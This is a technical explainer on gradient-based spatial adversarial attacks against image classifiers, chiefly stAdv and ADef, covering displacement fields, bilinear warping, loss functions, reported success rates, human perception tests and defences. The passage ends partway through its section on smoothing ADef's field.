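# Gradient-based spatial attacks on image classifiers: smooth pixel displacement fields optimised for misclassification

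## How an image can be attacked by moving its pixels

A gradient-based spatial attack makes a classifier give a wrong answer about an image by moving its pixels a short distance, usually no more than a few pixels. It bends the picture slightly without adding noise, and a person still recognises what it shows. The attack computes a separate shift for every pixel by following the gradient of the classifier's output, which is the direction in which small changes alter that output fastest. The two main attacks of this kind are stAdv (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018, *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*) and ADef (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018, *ADef*).

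### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the last layer produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier returns the label with the largest of these numbers. With the labels cat, dog and lorry, logits of 3, 2 and 0 become 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the classifier returns "cat".

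The loss measures how badly the network does on one image whose correct label is known. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the correct label is "cat", the loss here is 0.35. Altering the image so that the cat and dog logits swapped would raise the loss to 1.35 and change the network's answer to "dog". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

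An adversarial example is an altered image that looks like the original to a person but that the classifier labels differently. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful. The distinction affects how to interpret an attack's success rate, which is the share of attacked images on which it reaches its goal. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, many of them closely related, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from one dog breed to another, which is much easier than changing it from a dog to a lorry.

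An attack's measured success rate also depends on which images are counted. A classifier with 80% accuracy gets a fifth of its images wrong, and an untargeted attack counts as successful on those without changing anything. Alaifari and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

Defence remains difficult. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of published defences that fell to stronger attacks soon afterwards.

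### Why pixel distance misjudges movement

Most of this research concerns pixel-value attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel or subtract it. The simplest standard one is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Each pixel's value rises or falls by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the GoogLeNet network's label for a photograph. Such small steps work because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, steps of ε in the right directions change the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

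Researchers measure the size of such a change with an ℓp norm of the difference between the two images. The three common norms are ℓ0, the number of pixels that changed; ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the difference; and ℓ∞, the largest change to any one value. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, Alaifari and colleagues give the usual ℓ∞ limits as 0.1 to 0.3 for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 2/255 for ImageNet.

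Suppose an 8 × 8 image has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black and white. If the image is shifted one pixel to the right and the pattern continues at the left edge, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. The ℓ0 distance between the two images is therefore 64, the ℓ2 distance is √64 = 8, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1. These are the largest distances possible between two 8 × 8 images, but a viewer still sees the same stripes.

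One-pixel stripes are the extreme case. If the stripes are four pixels wide, the same shift changes only 16 pixels and the ℓ2 distance falls to 4. The ℓ∞ distance is still 1 because one sharp edge is enough to produce it, and most photographs contain sharp edges.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images close enough in an ℓp norm look alike, but that images can also look alike without being close in that norm. The first claim depends on what counts as "close enough", because some edits with a small ℓp norm, such as erasing a few important edges, change what a person sees (*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, 2022).

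Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, had already identified another fault in the ℓ2 distance. It stops growing once an object has moved so far that it no longer overlaps its old position, so a slight shift and a large shift with a rotation can be the same distance from the original. They instead measured the length of the path of intermediate images from the original to the transformed one, adding up the small differences between them. A classifier's invariance score is the average length of the shortest path that changes the label it assigns.

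Their results were early evidence that small geometric changes can fool a classifier. They tested a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using combinations of translation, rotation and scaling. For images with an average or lower invariance score, the transformed picture was hard to tell from the original. Accuracy was also a poor guide to invariance, since adding the third layer lowered the test error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance score strongly. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, later used gradient descent to look for such transformations on ImageNet networks.

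### The displacement field and the warp

Translations and rotations move the whole picture at once. A displacement field is more general. It assigns to every pixel position p = (u, v), with u counting columns from the left and v counting rows from the top, its own pair of numbers f(p) = (Δu, Δv). Papers also call it a flow field or a vector field. The warped image is

x_adv(p) = x(p + f(p))

The new value of pixel p is the original image's value at location p + f(p). The arrow at a pixel therefore points to where its new value comes from, opposite to the way the content appears to move. Shifting the stripes one pixel to the right requires f(p) = (−1, 0) everywhere. Values are looked up backward because this gives every output pixel a value, whereas pushing input pixels forward to new positions can leave gaps, as *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) explains.

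The location p + f(p) usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. Writing (u, v) for the location and (u_q, v_q) for the position of a neighbouring pixel q, the formula is

x_adv(p) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

Suppose p = (5, 5) and f(p) = (0.3, −0.4), so that the new value comes from (5.3, 4.6). With some made-up pixel values, the sum looks like this:

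| Neighbour q | Value x(q) | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.028 |
| (6, 4) | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.108 |
| (5, 5) | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.084 |
| (6, 5) | 1.0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.180 |

The products add up to 0.4, so the pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.4. Because the weights always add up to 1, a warp can never produce a value outside the image's existing range. A pixel-value attack doesn't guarantee this, so it may have to clip its result.

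A gradient-based attacker also needs to know how the pixel's value changes with a small change in f(p). Here the right-hand neighbours are brighter than the left-hand ones by 0.8 in both rows, so reading 0.1 pixels further to the right raises the value by 0.08. Reading 0.1 pixels further down raises it by only 0.01. Displacement has the most effect across an edge, where brightness changes sharply, and none within a uniformly bright patch of sky.

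Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. By the chain rule, multiplying this by the effect of f(p) on the pixel value gives the effect of f(p) on the loss. Copying the nearest pixel instead of interpolating would not work, because a tiny change in f(p) would then almost always leave the pixel value unchanged.

*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) developed this differentiable warp to improve classification. Its module lets a network straighten or crop its own input before classifying it, and is trained with ordinary backpropagation. On rotated MNIST digits, the module cut a convolutional network's error from 1.2% to 0.7%. Spatial attacks use the same kind of warp to cause misclassification.

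Interpolation blurs fine detail when the displacement is a fraction of a pixel. For example, shifting one-pixel black and white stripes by half a pixel makes every output pixel the average of a black pixel and a white one, so the image becomes a uniform grey square. Part of a spatial attack's effect on an image is therefore blurring rather than movement.

Most of the fields discussed below are translations, rotations or local bends. In a translation, f(p) is the same everywhere. In a rotation about the centre of the image, f(p) = Rp − p, where p is now measured from the centre and R is the rotation matrix. The displacement is zero at the centre and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Rotating an MNIST digit by 10°, for example, moves a corner pixel by 3.3 pixels. In a local bend, the displacement is zero over most of the image and rises smoothly to a peak in one place, such as where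 the stroke of a digit curves. One or two numbers are enough to describe a translation or a rotation, so only the bend needs a full displacement field.

### Two ways to measure a field

Pixel distance is a poor measure of movement, so these papers measure the size of the displacement field. Alaifari and colleagues use the length of its longest arrow. The displacement bound δ limits that length, so with δ = 1, no pixel takes its value from more than one pixel away. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of limit, and also considers versions that measure each arrow by its larger component or by the sum of the two.

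A small δ does not guarantee a good-looking image. Take a clean vertical edge, black on the left and white on the right, and let odd rows read one pixel to the right and even rows one pixel to the left:

| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original, every row | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Odd rows after the warp | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Even rows after the warp | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |

The straight edge has turned into a comb with teeth two pixels deep, though no displacement is longer than one pixel. A one-pixel translation has the same maximum displacement but would have kept the edge straight. Ruoss and colleagues show a real example in which a field of small but unrelated displacements makes a digit visibly pixelated.

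The comb differs from the translation in how much neighbouring arrows vary, and the neighbour bound, written γ, limits this variation. Neither component of f may differ by more than γ between a pixel and the ones directly above, below, left and right of it. The largest such difference is 0 in a translation and 2 in the comb. An attack can also discourage these differences without forbidding them by adding a smoothness penalty to its objective, as stAdv does.

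The two measures can rank the same fields in quite different orders. These are the values for a 28 × 28 image, in pixels:

| Field | Largest displacement | Largest neighbour difference |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by (−2, 1) | 2.2 | 0 |
| Rotation by 10° | 3.3 | 0.17 |
| Smooth bend, 1.5 pixels at its peak and about 4 pixels from peak to steepest point | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Alternate rows displaced left and right by 1 | 1 | 2 |

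The comb has the smallest displacement of the four but is the only one that makes the image look bad, so limiting the size of the displacement is not enough. Limiting only the difference between neighbouring pixels' displacements is not enough either, because it would allow a translation that carries the object out of the frame.

Both numbers are only proxies for what a person would notice. Alaifari and colleagues point out that different fields can produce the same image, so the size of a field is not a distance between two pictures. Shifting the stripes by two pixels, for instance, leaves the image unchanged, although the largest displacement is 2. A displacement below one pixel also does not guarantee a small change in brightness. In a worked example by Ruoss and colleagues, a displacement of at most half a pixel in each direction can change a pixel's value from 0.5 to anything between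 0.25 and 0.75.

### What the attacker has access to

An attack that searches by following gradients, also called a first-order attack, requires more than the ability to use the classifier. An attacker with white-box access knows the model well enough to compute gradients through it. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes the training data. Few real attackers have that much access, and NIST studies this case mainly to test systems against the worst adversary they could face. Xiao and colleagues assume white-box access based on a similar principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how the system works.

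An attacker without access to the target's gradients can train or obtain another classifier, called a surrogate model, compute the attack on it, and use the resulting image against the target. Adversarial examples often fool models other than the one they were computed on, but a particular image may not.

An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the classifier's output. If the output includes scores, such as softmax probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. A displacement field has two numbers per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 178,802 for a 299 × 299 photograph, and the simplest method changes them one at a time, using a query for each. Better methods need far fewer queries. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with under 1,000, though that figure is for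 evasion attacks in general, not for displacement fields.

The most restricted attacker sees only the final label. A small change to the image usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in. Attacks in this setting typically start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Random rotations and translations don't require this search, because three numbers describe each one and an attacker can try a few.

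## The stAdv attack

Xiao and colleagues find each displacement field by solving an optimisation problem, separately for every image and with white-box access to the classifier. The quantity that stAdv minimises has two parts:

L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f)

L_adv measures how far the classifier is from giving the label the attacker wants. L_flow is the smoothness penalty, which grows when neighbouring pixels move differently, and the weight τ sets how much it counts relative to L_adv. *ARMOR* (2026), a system that combines several attacks against classifiers that tell real images from fake ones, includes the same formula with only the symbols changed.

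### The logit margin

The label itself gives the attacker no gradient to follow, so Xiao and colleagues took a loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares logits instead. For a target label t, it is

L_adv = max(highest logit among the other labels − logit of t, −κ)

The earlier classifier gives logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for lorry, so L_adv starts at 1 if the attacker's target is dog and at 3 if it is lorry. The loss falls as the target's logit approaches the highest of the others, and reaches 0 when they tie. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by κ.

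Xiao and colleagues print κ without the minus sign, which would let the attack stop while another class still scored higher than the target. They set κ = 0 in their experiments, so the omission does not affect their results. Dumont's (2018) open-source implementation, stadv, uses −κ.

With κ = 0, the adversarial loss stops falling once the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes. After that, the only way to lower the objective further is to make the displacement field smoother, so the search tends to end at an image that the classifier only just misclassifies. Cross-entropy would keep falling even after that point, as the target's probability rose towards 1.

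### The smoothness penalty

The penalty is a form of total variation, a measure that originally came from removing noise from images:

L_flow(f) = Σ_p Σ_q √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. Each term is the length of the difference between two neighbouring displacements, and every pair of neighbours appears twice in the sum. Xiao and colleagues set τ = 0.05 in their main experiments. If displacements are in pixels and each pixel has four neighbours, some simple fields on a 28 × 28 image cost the following:

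| Field | L_flow | τ · L_flow |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image moves by one pixel | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel moves by one pixel | 8 | 0.4 |
| A 5 × 5 block moves by one pixel | 40 | 2 |
| 25 scattered pixels each move by one pixel | 200 | 10 |
| Alternate rows move left and right by one pixel | 3,024 | 151 |

The last column is in the same units as the logit margin. The penalty favours moving pixels together: an attacker with a margin of 3 to overcome would accept a penalty of 2 for moving the block if this closed the gap, but not a penalty of 10 for moving the same number of scattered pixels.

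For further examples in their appendix, Xiao and colleagues searched τ values from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find the least deformation that still fooled the network. At τ = 0.0005, the 25 scattered pixels would add only 0.1 to the total loss.

### Why displacements gather at edges

To lower the objective, the attack needs the effect of each displacement on L_adv. Suppose that pixel p reads its new value from a location between columns i and i + 1 and between rows j and j + 1, a fraction b of the way down from row j. Differentiating the bilinear interpolation formula with respect to Δu gives the local horizontal slope of the image:

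s_u = (1 − b) · [x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)] + b · [x(i+1, j+1) − x(i, j+1)]

This is the difference between the right-hand and left-hand neighbours, averaged over the two rows. Jaderberg and colleagues give the same derivative in a more general notation. The displacement at p affects only one pixel of the warped image, p itself, so the chain rule has a single term:

∂L_adv/∂Δu(p) = ∂L_adv/∂x_adv(p) · s_u

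The vertical component works the same way with the vertical slope. In a colour image, the three channels share one displacement, and the attack adds up their three products.

Suppose that brightening a certain pixel lowers L_adv at a rate of 1.5, so that the loss gradient there is −1.5. The effect of moving it depends entirely on its surroundings:

| Left neighbour | Right neighbour | Slope | Gradient for Δu |
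|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

The attack lowers the loss by sampling from further right in the top row and from further left in the bottom row. In the flat region, displacing a pixel has no effect, however strongly the classifier responds to it, but the fast gradient sign method can change a pixel there as easily as any other.

The top and bottom rows of the table correspond to the two sides of a bright pen stroke. If brightening both sides helps the attack, the pixels on each side take their values from the middle of the stroke, and the stroke becomes thicker. Displacements on opposite sides of the stroke can therefore point in opposite directions.

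The penalty further favours moving pixels at edges. Moving one pixel on its own adds 8τ = 0.4 to the objective for each pixel of distance, so the move lowers the objective only if the loss gradient with respect to its displacement is larger than 0.4. Where the intensity slope is 0.6, the loss gradient with respect to the pixel's value must be above about 0.67. A pixel in a flat region never moves alone, but it may move with its neighbours, since that reduces the penalty without visibly changing the image.

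Xiao and colleagues plotted displacement fields that fit this account. When stAdv made a classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 2, the displacements lay mostly along the edge of the digit and sometimes pointed in different directions along it. On a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the displacement fell on the bike, whether the target class was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat.

Xiao and colleagues take this concentration at edges as a sign of how important edges are for misleading classifiers, and connect it to the way networks extract edges in their early layers. The gradient offers a simpler explanation. If a classifier only added up the brightness of the whole image and ignored edges, its loss gradient would be the same at every pixel, but an attack on it would still move pixels only where the brightness changes. The concentration at edges follows from the warp, so it is weak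 evidence about what the network has learned.

### The solver

Xiao and colleagues minimise the objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses curvature, meaning how the gradient changes from place to place. Computing the full curvature would require about 2.5 million second derivatives for an MNIST field and 32 billion for a 299 × 299 photograph, so L-BFGS estimates it from the last few steps and gradients. At each iteration it computes a direction, and a backtracking line search tries a full step, then shorter ones until the objective falls enough.

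Each evaluation of the objective and its gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. In the demonstration included with Dumont's package, the solver took eight iterations and 73 evaluations to make the classifier label a 0 as a 2. The final value of the objective was 3.04, all of it from the smoothness penalty, because the margin term is 0 once an attack with κ = 0 succeeds.

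Bilinear interpolation causes a small problem when the attack starts from zero displacement. The slopes to the left and right of a pixel may differ there, and the stadv code uses the one on the right. A pixel of value 0.2 with a 0.8 on its left and a 0.2 on its right therefore has a gradient of zero, even though moving left would change its value. To avoid this, the demonstration starts from random displacements of up to one pixel in each direction.

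### What "smooth" means

The stAdv objective penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels but contains no constraint on them. Minimising it therefore makes the field less smooth whenever this reduces the adversarial loss by more than it increases the penalty. Engstrom and colleagues' description of the field as "constrained to be globally smooth" is thus not quite right.

The smoothness penalty sets a limit on the total distortion. If the search starts from the zero field and accepts only steps that lower the objective, the final weighted penalty, τL_flow, cannot exceed the starting margin. With a margin of 3 and τ = 0.05, L_flow can reach at most 60. But this limit applies to the sum over the whole image, and a single pixel could account for all of it by moving 7.5 pixels away from its neighbours. The limit also depends on the scale of the logits, since multiplying every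 logit by 10 raises it to 600 without changing any label. A bound γ on the difference between neighbouring displacements, like the one Ruoss and colleagues use, would rule out such a jump for every pair of neighbouring pixels and every model.

Total variation also penalises a sudden jump no more than a gradual change of the same size. If the displacement rises from 0 to 1 along a row, a single jump contributes a difference of 1, and ten steps of 0.1 also add up to 1. With squared differences, the penalty for the single jump would be ten times as large as for the ten steps. Total variation is useful in image denoising because it preserves sharp edges, but in a displacement field it allows tears, where one region slides past another.

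The smoothness penalty in stAdv compares only the displacements of neighbouring pixels. Translating the whole image by any distance therefore adds no penalty, so stAdv has no displacement bound δ. ADef, by contrast, tracks the longest displacement. *SSTA* (2023), which moves pixels only within the most prominent object in a photograph, replaces the smoothness penalty with a hard limit on the size of the field and adjusts that limit during the search.

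Dumont's code compares each pixel with its four diagonal neighbours and ignores the ones directly beside, above and below it, so researchers who use the package minimise a slightly different penalty from one that compares pixels side by side. If the pixels were coloured like a chessboard, diagonal neighbours would always have the same colour. A field that moved all the white pixels left and all the black pixels right would therefore incur no penalty except along the border, even though every pixel would move in the opposite direction to the pixels beside it.

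### How far the pixels moved

Xiao and colleagues report the average size of their fields as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared displacement. They do not give the unit. The stadv documentation describes displacements as pixel shifts, and the code adds them directly to pixel positions. However, Dumont and colleagues wrote that package for their own study of rotation-equivariant networks, so it does not settle which unit Xiao and colleagues used. Jaderberg and colleagues, whose warp stAdv borrows, let coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, which makes the unit half the image's width. A whole width is another possibility. The same numbers would then mean quite different distances:

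| Dataset | Reported size | If in pixels | If in half-widths | If in widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0518 | 0.05 px | 0.73 px | 1.45 px |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00276 | 0.003 px | 0.04 px | 0.09 px |
| ImageNet-type photographs | 0.000211 | 0.0002 px | 0.03 px | 0.06 px |

The displacements for the photographs seem unlikely to be in pixels, because even if one of the 89,401 pixels accounted for all the displacement, it would move by only 0.06 pixels, which would barely alter the image. The other units remain possible, so none of these conversions is safe to quote as a measurement. The value of τ is ambiguous for the same reason. If displacements are in half-widths, the penalty for a one-pixel move on MNIST is 14 times smaller than in the table above.

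Xiao and colleagues also report the root mean square of the differences between neighbouring displacements, summed over each pixel's neighbours. Dividing this by the size of the field gives a ratio that does not depend on the unit. The ratio is 0 for a translation and, with four neighbours, about 2.8 for unrelated displacements. Their averages give ratios of 0.16 for MNIST, 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 1.35 for the photographs.

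The MNIST fields were smooth, with large areas moving together. The fields on photographs were rough relative to the length of their displacements, about halfway between a translation and random displacements. This roughness may have been hard to see because the displacements were so short. A small total penalty can come from short displacements as well as from smooth fields.

### Success rates on ordinary networks

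Xiao and colleagues attacked three small networks on MNIST and two larger ones on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before attack | stAdv success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| MNIST | Model B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| MNIST | Model C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 93.16% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.82% | 98.84% |

These were targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. A larger model gave little protection, since the wide ResNet has about 100 times as many weights as the ResNet-32 and the attack still succeeded against it on nearly 99% of images.

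Other researchers have obtained similar rates. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), Aydin, Sen and colleagues wrote their own version of stAdv and fooled a ResNet-50 on 97.3% of CIFAR-10 images and an Inception-v3 network on 98.8% of ImageNet-type photographs. *SSTA* reports 100% on five ImageNet networks. Two of the five, ViT and Swin, are transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks that Xiao and colleagues attacked.

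These rates show that a gradient search nearly always finds a field that works, but not how small that field can be, because the objective does not cap displacement. A success rate under a fixed displacement bound would be more informative, since the attack would succeed less often against a more resistant model. Without a bound, the attack may just distort the image further to fool such a model, so the images have to be judged on how they look.

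### What viewers noticed

Xiao and colleagues tested how realistic the attacked images looked to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They attacked 600 ImageNet-type photographs and showed each result beside its original for two seconds. Participants then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. In total, 93 people made 2,740 judgements, with at most 50 per person.

Participants chose the attacked image 47.01% of the time (±1.96 points), compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the images apart. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacked images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones. The gap from 50% is small, but chance would not easily produce it, since 2,740 coin tosses land within 1.9 points of 50% about 95% of the time. People who recognised the original in 6% of trials and guessed in the rest would give the same result.

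The question was also lenient, because a slightly bent lamp post can look realistic to someone who sees it for two seconds and has no reason to look for bends. Aydin and colleagues let participants view the images for as long as they wanted and asked whether the right-hand image was the same as the left-hand one or a slightly distorted version of it. Participants called the stAdv image the same in 50.51% of cases, compared with 87.01% when the two images were identical. The test used only ten photographs.

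In the *SSTA* study, participants could zoom in and had 100 seconds per image, and they spotted more than 90% of the stAdv images. The longer inspection is only part of the reason. Both later studies measured distortion with LPIPS, a neural-network measure of the distance between images, calibrated against human judgements. The average for stAdv was 0.021 in Aydin and colleagues' ImageNet-type test and 0.16 in the *SSTA* study, more than seven times as large. Because stAdv sets no limit on the size of the displacements, two research groups can run nominally the same attack and produce images of very different quality.

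### Blurring the image first

A defender might try to undo the attack by blurring each image before classifying it. Xiao and colleagues replaced every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. The networks then classified the following shares of the stAdv images correctly:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after blurring | 59.00% | 64.22% | 79.71% | 45.12% | 50.12% |

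"Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples" summarises recovery from stAdv as around 50%, compared with about 70% for the fast gradient sign method and about 80% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The summary fits the CIFAR-10 networks better than the MNIST ones, and Model C recovered from stAdv as well as networks did from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Blurring may help less against displacement than against noise because it removes less of the change. If noise raises or lowers each pixel at random by the same amount, averaging over a 3×3 window reduces it to about a third of its size. If a vertical edge instead moves by half a pixel, one column of pixels changes by 0.5, and after averaging, three columns each change by about 0.17. The total change is the same and its ℓ2 size falls only to 58%, so the edge is blurred but still displaced.

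Xiao and colleagues then treated the blur as a layer of the network and ran stAdv again. The success rate returned to nearly 100%, so the defence helps only against an attacker who does not know about it. The blur is a linear averaging operation, so gradients pass through it and the attack can optimise a field that still works after blurring.

### Networks trained to resist pixel changes

Adversarial training was a more serious test. Xiao and colleagues used three versions of it. One trains on images from the fast gradient sign method, and ensemble adversarial training also uses images that fooled other networks. The third uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps in place of a single large one. In all three, the training images contained pixel-value changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but no displaced pixels. The stAdv success rates were:

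| Network | Fast gradient sign training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32.62% | 48.07% | 48.38% |
| Model B | 50.17% | 46.14% | 49.82% |
| Model C | 30.44% | 28.82% | 28.13% |
| ResNet-32 | 43.36% | 36.89% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 31.66% | 29.56% | 31.6% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on under 5% of MNIST images and 8 to 21% of CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these defences work much less well against pixel displacement.

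The strength of this evidence depends on which network the gradients came from, which is unclear from the paper. Xiao and colleagues write that they generated the examples "in the white-box setting" and then "test different defense methods against these samples". If they computed each field on the defended network, training on pixel changes cut a fully informed attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to between 28 and 50%, which would be substantial protection. If they instead used undefended networks as surrogates, computing the fields on them and passing the finished images to the defended networks, an attacker with the defended network's gradients might do much better.

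Some details support the surrogate reading. In a separate example, Xiao and colleagues made attacked versions of a photograph of a cinema, all with the target label "missile", and tested them on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 network. The network labelled the two pixel-value versions "cinema" again but still labelled the stAdv version "missile". The low rates for Carlini and Wagner's attack also support this reading, because the same attack did much better when Aydin and colleagues used it on adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. It fooled them on 66% of images after fast gradient sign training and 68% after PGD training.

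In the same experiment, stAdv fooled only 30% and 27%, reversing the ranking of the two attacks. The networks and settings differed from those of Xiao and colleagues, so the experiment can't show which reading of the earlier paper is correct. But it does undermine the general claim that displacement is harder to defend against than changes to pixel values. Later researchers tested displacement attacks on robust networks with clear white-box access.

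### Moving only the colours

The people who noticed stAdv's changes mostly saw bent edges. Aydin and colleagues argue that the distortions are visible mainly because they change brightness, and human vision is more sensitive to distortions in brightness than in colour. Image and video compression stores colour less precisely than brightness for the same reason.

Chroma-shift, an alternative to stAdv, converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels. It applies the displacement field only to the colour channels, then recombines the three. Colours may spill slightly over the outline of an object, but the outline does not move. The gradient is still the loss gradient multiplied by the local slope, but the slope is now a change in colour. A sharp edge between black and white has no colour on either side, so the attack cannot change it.

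Chroma-shift has no smoothness penalty. A stricter version passes each displacement component through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1 pixel and so gives the attack a real displacement bound. LPIPS is lower for images that look more alike:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | Photograph success | Photograph LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
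| Chroma-shift | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| Chroma-shift, under one pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

Participants called the chroma-shifted image the same as the original in 77.53% of cases. This was much closer than stAdv's result to the 87.01% for identical images. The bounded version's limit makes about one attack in eight fail. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's pixel-value attack did at least as well as either version of chroma-shift, so moving pixels is not always the least visible way to fool a network.

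The method needs colourful images. Aydin and colleagues excluded 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 97 of the 1,000 photographs because they were not colourful enough, and they could not use the attack on MNIST. Converting every image to greyscale is an obvious defence because it discards the channels that the attack changes, but it also discards information that the classifier uses. In their tests, the conversion lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 93.7% to 86.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% for the photographs.

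## The ADef attack and the effect of more smoothing

ADef searches directly for a small displacement field that changes the label, whereas stAdv weighs misclassification against smoothness. Gauksson first presented ADef in a master's thesis, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017), and Alaifari and colleagues came across stAdv only while writing their paper. Like stAdv, ADef needs white-box access.

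### One step of the algorithm

ADef adapts DeepFool, a pixel-value attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2015. Both attacks approximate the network's output as linear near the current image. They compute the smallest change that would make two labels' scores equal under this approximation, apply it, and repeat if the network still gives the correct label. Alberti (2019), in *Adversarial deformations for DNNs*, presents the two algorithms side by side. The main difference is that ADef uses the gradient with respect to displacements instead of pixel values.

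Let G be the amount by which the correct label's logit exceeds the logit of some other label, the candidate. Let a(p) be the rate at which the candidate gains on the correct label as pixel p's displacement f(p) grows from zero. As in stAdv, a(p) depends on the slope of the image at p, so the field concentrates at edges. The two labels should tie when

Σ_p a(p) · f(p) = G

This is a single equation with two unknowns per pixel, so it has infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the least-squares solution, which has the smallest sum of squared displacements:

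f(p) = G · a(p) / Σ_q |a(q)|²

Each pixel moves in proportion to its effect on the gap. The scale of the logits doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100.

Suppose a strip of five pixels has values 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, forming a blurry bright stroke on a black background. The network gives cat a logit of 3 and dog a logit of 2, so G = 1. Brightening pixel 2 or pixel 4 by 0.1 raises dog's logit by 0.2 relative to cat's, and the other pixels have no effect. Brightness rises by 0.5 per pixel at pixel 2 and falls by 0.5 per pixel at pixel 4, so a is 2 × 0.5 = 1 at pixel 2 and −1 at pixel 4. The squares of these two values add up to 2, so the displacements are 0.5 and −0.5.

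Pixels 2 and 4 therefore take their new values from points halfway towards the centre of the stroke. Both values rise from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes the stroke thicker. Each rise adds 2 × 0.25 to the score for dog, and the labels tie at 3.

When the search converges to a decision boundary, the two classes are tied and the image is not yet misclassified, so ADef enlarges the total field by 20% on MNIST and 10% on ImageNet. In the example, an extra 20% makes the displacements 0.6 and −0.6 and puts dog ahead by 0.2.

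This classifier was linear, so one step was enough. A real network's gradients change as the image changes, so one step may close only part of the gap. ADef then warps the image, recomputes the gradients and takes another step. Its candidate label may also change between steps, because each time it computes a field for every candidate and uses the field whose largest displacement is smallest. Alaifari and colleagues allowed all nine wrong digits as candidates on MNIST, but only the label with the second-highest probability on ImageNet.

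### Smoothing the field

The least-squares field can vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each displacement with a weighted average of those around it. The filter's standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches.

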